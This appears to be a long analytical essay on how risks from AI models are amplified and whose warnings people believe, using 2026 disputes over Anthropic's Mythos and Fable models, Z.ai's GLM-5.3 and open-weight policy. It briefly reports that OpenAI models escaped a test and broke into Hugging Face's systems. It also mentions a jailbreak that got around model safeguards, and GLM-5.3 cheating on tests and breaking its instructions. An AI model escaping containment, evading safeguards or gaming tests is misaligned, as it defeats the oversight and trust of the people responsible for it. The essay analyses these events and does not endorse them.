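Kasperson and colleagues thought adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message. A technical reader can accept the fact in the first row and still reject the inference in the second, but a headline usually presents them together.

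On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safety filters. Three days later the US government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards.

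Anthropic now argued that the risk was small. It had reviewed a demonstration of the method, which found a few simple, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It also said that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by leading companies if it became the general rule. This is consistent with the April warning, which was about what the model could do without restrictions. The June statement was about one narrow way around the filters. But anyone who saw only the headlines would have read that the company was alarmed in the spring and reassuring in the summer.

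Officials treated the jailbreak as a sign that hostile actors could get past the safeguards, while many users saw the order as a sign that a model they relied on could disappear in an evening. The developer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, introduced Anthropic's statement with the words "Well this is nuts". Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that companies and developers around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology.

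One day after the shutdown, Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, launched the open-weight GLM-5.2. Its founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed how open the new model was. An analyst whom Shen quoted thought a rise in Zhipu's shares showed that investors had seen an opportunity. The order can't have caused the launch, because training such a model takes more than a day, but it made the launch look like a response. So an order meant to keep a powerful closed model away from foreigners probably made an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, more attractive. Shen gave no figures for how many users switched, so the size of this effect is unknown.

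Arguments about the danger soon diverged. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI was months away from greatly increasing cyber threats. It also reported that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using such a model, and that Aisle, an AI security company, said its own system was beating Mythos on several tests. This suggested that people had overstated how special Mythos was. But if other tools could do the same work, AI hacking in general was more dangerous, even though Mythos itself added less to the danger.

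Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the Five Eyes that powerful hacking tools were spreading, but used this point to argue against the restrictions. He took the danger at least as seriously as the officials did, but concluded that governments should focus on securing computer systems because export bans on leading models could not stop the spread.

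The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributed the change to the company's security commitments. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. A common scale would at least let companies, officials and reporters describe the same finding in the same terms.

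Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would spread has held up, since AISI reported in December that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5.

### One breach, two meanings

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In Slovic's terms, the incident had very high signal value because it was new and involved systems that few people understand, but people could reasonably disagree about what it signaled.

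Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew attention to the defense, which had not needed a competitor's permission. Advocates of open release could add that the attacking models came from a company that mostly sells closed models, so keeping weights private had not prevented the harm.

People who favor limits cared most that AI models had broken into a real company at all. OpenAI could at least stop its own models and investigate what they had done. If someone ran an equally capable open-weight model, nobody else could do either. Papadatos of SaferAI also objected that a hospital may not be able to repeat Delangue's success.

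Each side relied on true facts, but those facts do not measure the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. The attackers were not open-weight models, so the breach shows only indirectly what such models could do. The defenders worked at a company with unusual expertise in AI, so their success shows little about how an ordinary security team would do. A more informative question is whether the best open-weight model could have carried out the same attack in July, or a few months later.

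### Is there a true risk to exaggerate?

Critics, including Rayner (1988) in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*, have objected to the framework since it first appeared. According to the later review's summary, he argued that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and then describes how society distorts it. *Risk, flora and fauna*, a 2016 conference paper, compared this picture to faulty wiring between the experts and everyone else. A writer at the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research center, asked whether an amplified risk has become "louder or riskier".

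The original article rejected the idea of a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. It treated social responses as part of the risk, because the losses after Three Mile Island were real even if the radiation killed nobody. But it also introduced its puzzle by comparing public reactions with expert assessments, and it is hard to call a response amplified without some baseline. There is no agreed baseline for open-weight models. AISI can measure how many months a model trails the best closed ones in ability, but specialists disagree about how much harm that ability will cause. So nobody can yet show that the press exaggerated the danger of Mythos, or that programmers underrated it.

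Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, suggested defining amplification without a baseline, as something people accuse each other of when they disagree about a risk. When they analyzed how people discussed outbreaks of animal disease, they found that their informants already had phrases for it, such as "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering". In the debate over open-weight models, accusations of hype from one side and complacency from the other fit this description well.

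Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, studied the effects of such accusations over time. They drew on ten focus groups and 13 interviews with farmers, vets, officials, scientists, journalists and members of the public about diseases such as bird flu. They had expected ordinary people to correct their first impressions by listening to experts, but found no sign of this. Each group kept its own view and explained why the others were wrong, for example by saying that the others reasoned badly or had something to gain.

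The researchers then built a computer simulation in which two groups repeatedly tell each other how serious a risk is. Suppose a safety researcher rates the danger of a release at 8 out of 10 and a programmer rates it at 2. If each treated the other's number as information, they might both move towards 5. But if the programmer believes that safety researchers quadruple every danger, the programmer will interpret the 8 as a 2, and if the safety researcher believes that programmers divide every danger by four, the safety researcher will interpret the 2 as an 8. Both then keep their original estimates and gain fresh evidence that the other is biased.

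In the simulation, ordinary amplification alone pushed the two groups apart, and mutual suspicion pushed them much further. When the suspicion took more complicated forms, some anxiety and economic damage remained indefinitely after the outbreak ended. The result partly follows from the assumptions, since the model had only two groups and the researchers programmed them to discount each other. The simulation shows that this mechanism could polarize people, but not that it has done so in the debate over open weights.

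Another criticism is that the framework describes events afterwards but does not predict them. It would have been little help in forecasting the responses to the two warnings above. GPT-2 and Mythos were both new, led to dramatic coverage and divided experts. But many researchers mocked the GPT-2 warning, while an export-control order followed the Mythos warning. Someone using the framework can list the features that mattered in each case, but can't calculate how they will combine.

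In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues largely accepted this. They called it a framework, not a theory, and said it was useful for organizing evidence and suggesting hypotheses to test. They also described a study of the American opioid crisis, which found that the framework helped explain why the public reacted so little to early signs but could not show which response would have been appropriate. The study also found that the framework gave too little weight to economic incentives, which is a serious gap in a debate between companies that sell competing models.

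The review also covered changes since 1988. Social media lets anyone act as a station, and its algorithms promote posts that provoke a reaction. Some research suggests that people tie their own interests to debates about risk to promote themselves. Other research found that social media can make the same risk seem larger to one audience and smaller to another. A study of offshore wind farms found that claims about benefits can also grow as people repeat them. This applies to open weights, where claims about cheap, independent AI pass through the same newspapers, forums and company blogs as the warnings, and the people who repeat them also choose what to leave out.

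## Who is believed when the same danger is reported?

Few people can test a warning about a model themselves, so most judge the person giving it. Psychologists call this source credibility. Since Hovland, Janis and Kelley's *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), they have usually divided it into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how likely the audience thinks a speaker is to know the truth, and trustworthiness is how likely it thinks the speaker is to report it honestly. A company that builds models with hacking abilities clearly knows the subject, so people who dismiss its warning usually doubt its honesty. An audience may trust a philosopher who has never run such a model to be honest, but doubt the philosopher's expertise.

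### Experiments on who persuades

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students short articles on four current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear submarine and whether television would close cinemas. Some students read an article attributed to a source that most of them trusted, while others read the same text attributed to a source that most of them distrusted. For the submarine article, the trusted source was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the distrusted one was *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

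The students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles and again right after. The researchers subtracted the share who had moved away from an article's position from the share who had moved towards it. The net shift was 23 percent for the trusted sources and 6.6 percent for the distrusted ones. The gap was widest for the submarine article, which moved a net 36 percent of readers when attributed to Oppenheimer and none when attributed to *Pravda*. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. The students remembered the facts equally well whatever the source, so they had taken in the distrusted articles without accepting them.

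Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by about 11 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by about 7. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this idea in a similar experiment by reminding half the participants, three weeks later, who had been speaking. The difference returned among those participants.

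Psychologists gave the name "sleeper effect" to a delayed increase in how persuasive a message from a distrusted source is, and then had trouble reproducing it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined the results of many experiments in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found the effect mainly when the arguments were strong and people learned about the source after the message. Readers of a company's warning normally see the company's name first, and its critics keep repeating the name afterwards. Both make the warning less likely to become more persuasive over time.

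In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed students a newspaper interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued that courts should have more power or less. The prosecutor was persuasive whichever side he took. The criminal had little effect when he argued for less power, which would have suited him, but when he argued for more, he persuaded readers at least as well as the prosecutor did. An audience that can see no selfish reason for a statement is more likely to think the speaker believes it.

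The speaker also matters less to people who have a stake in the question. For *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had students listen to a proposal that everyone should pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some heard that the requirement would start the next year, others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether they attributed the proposal to a national commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. Students who might have to take the exam responded mostly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mostly to the source.

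This suggests that an engineer who works with open-weight models every day would examine a warning more closely than a newspaper reader would. But the comparison is imperfect, because the students with a stake in the exam could judge the arguments for themselves, while an engineer may care a great deal about a claim that only a few specialists have the equipment to check.

### Why trust is hard to win back

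Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. An accident or a lie is a definite event that people notice, while good management mostly consists of days when nothing happens. He also thought people give bad news more weight and find those who bring it more believable. Once people distrust an organization, they tend to avoid contact that might change their minds.

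He tested the main claim with 103 college students, who imagined living near a large nuclear power plant. They rated how strongly each of 45 news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad events, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had far more effect than the good ones. The only good event that had much effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal authority to shut the plant down.

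The students were rating imaginary events at an industry that many Americans already feared, so the result might partly reflect their existing attitudes. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004, *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*) examined this by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with firm opinions gave more weight to events that fitted their views, and the stronger effect of bad news was clearest among people whose views were in the middle. Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002) found that people who already trusted the nuclear industry took both good and bad news about it more favorably than people who did not.

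For open weights, this means a false alarm probably loses a company the most trust among people who haven't yet made up their minds. Programmers who were already suspicious of OpenAI in 2019 could treat GPT-2 as confirmation of their suspicions, and those who admired the company could treat it as sensible caution. Slovic's idea that people believe the bearers of bad news also fits this debate poorly. Bad news about a nuclear plant usually comes from critics or reporters and hurts the company, whereas much of the bad news about open weights comes from companies whose competitors it hurts.

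### The same arguments from different advocates

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) studied whether people's belief in an advocate depends on the advocate's apparent values. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, and American states were debating whether to require the vaccine for schoolgirls. About 1,500 American adults first answered questions about their values. Those who preferred clear social ranks and wanted the government to leave individuals alone tended to think the vaccine was riskier than did those who preferred equality and thought society should look after its members.

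Some participants then read a balanced pair of arguments with no names attached, and the gap between the groups widened. Others read the arguments as the opinions of invented experts, each with a photograph and a list of made-up publications from which participants could guess the expert's values.

The gap widened further when the expert who seemed to share a group's values took the side the group already leaned towards. It shrank when the experts swapped sides and an apparently traditional, individualist expert defended the vaccine while an egalitarian one attacked it, even though the arguments were the same. Participants seem to have treated shared values as a sign that an expert was trustworthy, as cultural cognition would predict.

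The experiment used members of the general public, and nobody knows whether engineers judge each other in the same way. If they do, they might infer shared values from a person's work more than from their politics. They would then see a developer who has published open models for years as one of their own, and a warning from that developer would resemble the swapped condition in the vaccine experiment. One such developer issued a warning in August 2026.

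### Z.ai warns about its own model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model and the company strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai had built the model by giving GLM-5.2 much more practice on tasks such as programming. Its description of the model on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the model's hacking ability to this extra training and says the ability grew faster than the company had expected.

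Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, compared the company's published scores on several hacking tests with those it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack on known flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% |
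| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Attack-development tasks completed, out of 869 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 130 | 247 |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at turning them into attacks. Z.ai also said its models had found 2,436 flaws in real software. Outsiders could check few of these at first, because companies usually keep flaws secret until they are fixed. The company noze counted 53 public ones on 18 August (*GLM-5.3*, 2026).

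Z.ai asked for much less than the American companies had. It planned a short delay, limited the most sensitive functions of its own service to verified users, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also argued that small security teams should not depend on a few closed providers for such tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quoted its slogan that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the weights after release. The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early according to noze.

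The delay made Z.ai a little like the criminal who argued for stronger courts, since a company that wants developers to adopt its model has something to lose by withholding it. But a company can also advertise a model by calling it dangerously good at something, as critics accused OpenAI of doing in 2019. The security partners were a much weaker check than the citizens' board that impressed Slovic's students. Z.ai chose them itself, and before they had finished their work, it announced when it expected to publish.

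### The government and the competitor

On 17 September the American government's testing body, CAISI, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had scored its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at 24 percent on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 at 32 percent. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Z.ai's table lists 24.4 and 32.2 for the same two models. That agreement makes Z.ai's figures more believable, though the company may have copied the older scores from published results.

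CAISI sells no models, but it belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, so a reader in Beijing might distrust it too. Its assessments mainly report measurements. Its assessment of Kimi K3 recommended no policy and described how the simulated network differed from a real one.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with a post by Fasano and colleagues comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted in April. They concluded that both models could build complete attacks without human help, and found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. They contrasted GLM-5.3's release with Project Glasswing, through which defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The post was therefore both a warning about a competitor's model and a defense of Anthropic's own policy.

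Two later tests support the claim about ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This matches Z.ai's statement that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on such tests. The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

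The three main sources had different reasons to slant their claims. Z.ai gained if people thought its model was strong and lost if they thought it was too dangerous to release. Anthropic gained if people thought open release was dangerous, but it also had to concede that a cheaper competitor had come close to its best-known model. CAISI had no product to promote. When sources with such different interests report the same ability, readers have more reason to believe it than if only one had reported it.

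### How people responded

Developers mostly welcomed the launch. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find flaws in websites and that he expected it to be "a boon for defensive security work". *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported both this and a much darker view from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who was urging organizations to scan their own systems with AI before attackers did. The article noted that OpenAI would like them to use its products for this.

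Programmers who discussed the launch online often took Z.ai's side for practical reasons. Some complained that closed American models had refused to help with ordinary security repairs. One had watched GLM-5.3 carry out a full simulated attack, accepted that criminals might use it too, and still thought it fair for everyone to have it. Another contrasted Anthropic's talk of adversaries with the Chinese company's quiet work on repairing American software. People who comment on a launch are often enthusiasts, so they can't represent developers in general. But few of them seem to have doubted that the model could hack, and many saw the danger Z.ai described as a reason to want it.

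In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, admitted to having wondered whether Z.ai's models could be as good as they looked. A laboratory can raise its scores by training a model for the tests, and Lambert thought Z.ai probably cared slightly more about public tests than OpenAI or Anthropic did. He still judged the scores genuine and accepted the danger as Z.ai described it. He called the spread of strong hacking abilities inevitable and didn't think that withholding this one model would reduce the danger much. He said that Z.ai's precautions would barely matter once the weights were public, and he wanted governments or industry coalitions to help everyone prepare.

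Safety and security specialists responded in more varied ways. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. He took it as a sign that risk management in China was maturing. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people have downloaded a model, which Z.ai had conceded.

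Some security researchers had been worried since GLM-5.2 came out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described their concern in June that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals could run teams of hacking agents privately on such a model. Anthropic gave similar reasons three months later, so people can agree with its warning without trusting the company.

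*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the launch had lent both sides of the debate credibility, but that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. It noted that Kimi K3 had never gained full control of the browser software in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models had done so in 20 on average. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher overall than Kimi K3 on the same test, and the article appeared before CAISI and Anthropic had published their results.

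Press headlines varied even when they described the same source. In August, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) used the cautious verb "claims" for Z.ai, while Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) treated the news mainly as a race between countries. Six weeks later, headlines about Anthropic used both "finds", in Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026), and "claims", in Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026). These few headlines give no sign that reporters consistently trusted one company over the other.

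Retelling also changed the facts a little. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) described 1,097 of the flaws Z.ai had found as medium to high in severity, while Axios described more than 1,000 of them as high or critical. When Irregular's report came out in October, AsiaOne's headline was about complex cyberattacks, while Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, stressed that the model had broken its instructions in separate tests. The first headline would probably make readers worry about criminals using GLM-5.3, and the second about whether anyone could rely on it.

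### Why the comparison is rough

Hovland and Weiss's experiment changed only the name on the article, but the three reports on GLM-5.3 differed in much more than their source. When Z.ai reported the danger, the weights were still private and it had already chosen to delay their release. The weights had been public for about three weeks when CAISI reported and five when Anthropic did, so nobody could withdraw them. Each later report also repeated much of what readers had already heard, so a mild response to Anthropic might reflect boredom as easily as distrust.

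The messages also differed. Z.ai focused mostly on finding flaws, which defenders need to do, and Anthropic on building attacks and on poor safeguards. Z.ai was addressing investors and developers who might adopt its model, while Anthropic wrote partly for policymakers. Anthropic's warning came two months after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that closed laboratories stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, and that critics feared regulatory capture.

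So the case can't show how much a company's name changes belief. It does show that a claim about a model's hacking ability can be widely accepted even when its sources are rivals. The people quoted here disagreed mainly about what to do about it, and they might have disagreed no matter who had spoken first. Measuring a change in opinion would require at least asking the same developers before and after each report, and nobody seems to have done that.

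An inexpensive experiment could test whether software developers who distrust the source of a warning doubt the danger itself or only the remedy. A researcher could write one accurate summary of what GLM-5.3 can do and send it to a few hundred developers, attributing it at random to Z.ai, CAISI or Anthropic. Each developer would estimate the danger and then say whether a delay or a legal limit would be justified.

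## Does a commercial interest discredit a warning?

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored close to the best American models on tests and cost far less. Within days, officials, investors and companies arguing over open weights were accusing one another of hiding business interests behind talk of safety or freedom. Nearly all of them had something to gain, so the accusations were hard to dismiss.

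### From a rumored ban to an open letter

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American customers who had no license. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left the government.

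David Sacks, a venture capitalist and outside adviser to the White House on AI, had written on X the day before that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, those labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models.

In public, the government took a narrower position. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open-weight models that week but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a specialist said that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open-weight, and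 that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as such. A company that had built its product on Kimi K3 would still have had reason to worry.

On 24 July, NVIDIA and 24 other companies and organizations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and the final list included Amazon. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories.

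By Monday 27 July, Anthropic was the only leading American lab that had refused to sign. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* collected the reactions. Sacks wrote that the rest of the industry needed to watch the company "like a hawk". Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, thought Anthropic held back because open weights compete with its business. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found Anthropic's absence more interesting than the names of those who signed.

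Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied late that evening on the company's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote.

The letter's supporters got most of what they wanted. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced AI left out open models. In the preceding weeks, senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, but backed off for the time being after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

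### What the letter and the reply disagree about

Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter, and a comparison of the two texts bears him out.

| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and control | Open weights let firms and universities build on strong models cheaply and keep control of their data | The same | Yes |
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry in models, chips, cloud services and applications | True for at least some uses | Mostly |
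| Loss of control | Developers can't control released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace | Developers can hardly monitor or protect released weights, and can't withdraw them | Yes |
| A ban | The wrong response to the risk | Useless against attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses | Yes |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted legal measures should deal with unlawful copying | The government should crack down on industrial-scale copying | Mostly |
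| Safeguards | Many outsiders can find flaws and improve protections | Open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder | No |
| Attack and defense | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Broad access may help attackers more, above all in biology | No |
| Testing | Favors evaluation, and protections tied to demonstrated harms | Tests before release should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models | Unclear |
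| Chip sales to China | Not mentioned | The United States should stop them | Unclear |

The two outright disagreements are both forecasts about who will benefit, and in both the two sides were partly addressing different claims. Amodei rejected the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories had written only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. Their argument about defenders concerned cybersecurity, where a company that finds a flaw can repair it. Amodei's example came from biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defense would take years even at the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried covid vaccines into use. The letter doesn't mention biology, so the signatories could be right about hacking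 and Amodei right about viruses.

The disagreement over testing could matter more. A required test that a model can fail limits release. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters to the service and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters because users can remove them. The same test could therefore stop more open-weight models than closed ones, even if regulators applied it evenly. Amodei wanted testing to settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" without saying whether these included mandatory tests. There were more than 270 signatories, so they probably didn't all agree.

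People with no model to sell have proposed mandatory tests too. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, suggested that every AI model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before companies could offer it on the American market.

The Next Web also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had argued against the export order on its own models, saying that other models offered the same ability, so restricting one took that ability away only from people who follow the rules. About 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, had signed a letter making a similar point. The signatories of the July letter could say the same about Chinese models. But the article also offered a defense that Anthropic hadn't given. It said the company wanted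 to sell access to a model it still controlled, which is different from publishing a file that anyone can copy and change forever. The Next Web called this position coherent and "extremely convenient".

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks thought Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks believes that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which would drive out start-ups and open-source models.

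A safety rule could plausibly favor large companies because complying with it costs a small company as much as a large one. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million for each new model. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would spend about 0.03 percent of that. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half of its revenue. A developer that gives its weights away would also find it harder to pass the cost on, since many of its users pay it nothing.

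The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that Baptists and bootleggers both supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, which gave the laws a respectable justification. The bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal shops closed because they profited when that happened.

The bootleggers' profit from a ban on alcohol doesn't settle whether the Baptists are right about drink. Similarly, Anthropic might profit from a testing rule that would also prevent attacks. The same mix of motives exists among opponents of restriction, since Mozilla and many academics defend openness on principle, alongside companies that expect to make money from it.

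Amodei answered the charge in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn thought Sacks' fears were exaggerated and noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though big chains probably find it easier to comply.

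The exemptions address the complaint that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but not the complaint about open weights, because an open-weight model that threatens Anthropic's sales is likely to be too capable to qualify for an exemption. The most capable models are also the ones most likely to be dangerous, so a company that cared only about safety and a company that cared only about profit could draw the line in the same place. A company's motive therefore can't be inferred from where it draws the line.

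Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is better evidence about motive, because he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Like the criminal who argued for stronger courts in Walster's experiment, he spoke against his apparent interest. But he spoke out only after several days of public criticism, when supporting a ban would have been damaging. He also asked for measures that would hurt Chinese competitors, including an end to chip sales and a crackdown on distillation. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, so Anthropic had a more direct commercial grievance than anyone else in the dispute.

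The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* investigation seems to contradict Amodei. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. "Restrictions" could mean the chip controls and distillation measures that Amodei supports openly, in which case both accounts are true. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without knowing what the companies asked for in private.

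### Who gains from which position

Anthropic's critics also had business interests. Forlini (2026) argued in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone speaking out against a ban stood to benefit from preventing one. The table lists the main interests on both sides.

| Who | How they make money | Position in July 2026 | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
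| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | No ban, but chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory tests | Slower competition from cheap models of similar ability |
| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models; has also published some open weights | Signed the letter | Less chance that the government will decide which models companies may release |
| NVIDIA | Sells the chips that models run on | Led the letter | More customers for chips |
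| Microsoft and Amazon | Rent out computing power and sell AI services | Signed | Fees from customers who run open models on their machines |
| Replit and similar firms | Sell products built on other companies' models | Signed | Lower prices and more control over the models |
| Venture capital firms | Own stakes in start-ups | Many signed | Higher value for the open-model companies they own |

For example, Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in AI, signed alongside Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open-weight models that it has funded. According to Forlini, NVIDIA has a further reason to like open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers but are trying to depend less on its chips, so the many companies that run open models could become its main buyers. Amodei's first demand, an end to sales of powerful chips to China, would reduce NVIDIA's sales.

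*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than closed models of equal ability. Closed labs therefore have a lot to lose if customers switch to save money. Björkegren also notes that OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in 2015 but became secretive around the time its models became commercially useful. The company gave safety as its reason, but other observers noted that secrecy would also let it keep more of the value its models created.

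Some companies have commercial interests on both sides of the debate over open-weight models. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, yet all three investors signed a letter that Anthropic refused to sign.

Business interest also predicts positions poorly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all make money from closed models, yet two signed and one didn't, and OpenAI and Google decided only over a weekend. Forlini argues that OpenAI signed to avoid government interference. If it hadn't signed, someone could just as easily have argued that it wanted to avoid cheap competition. Since business interest could explain either choice, it does little to explain why OpenAI signed.

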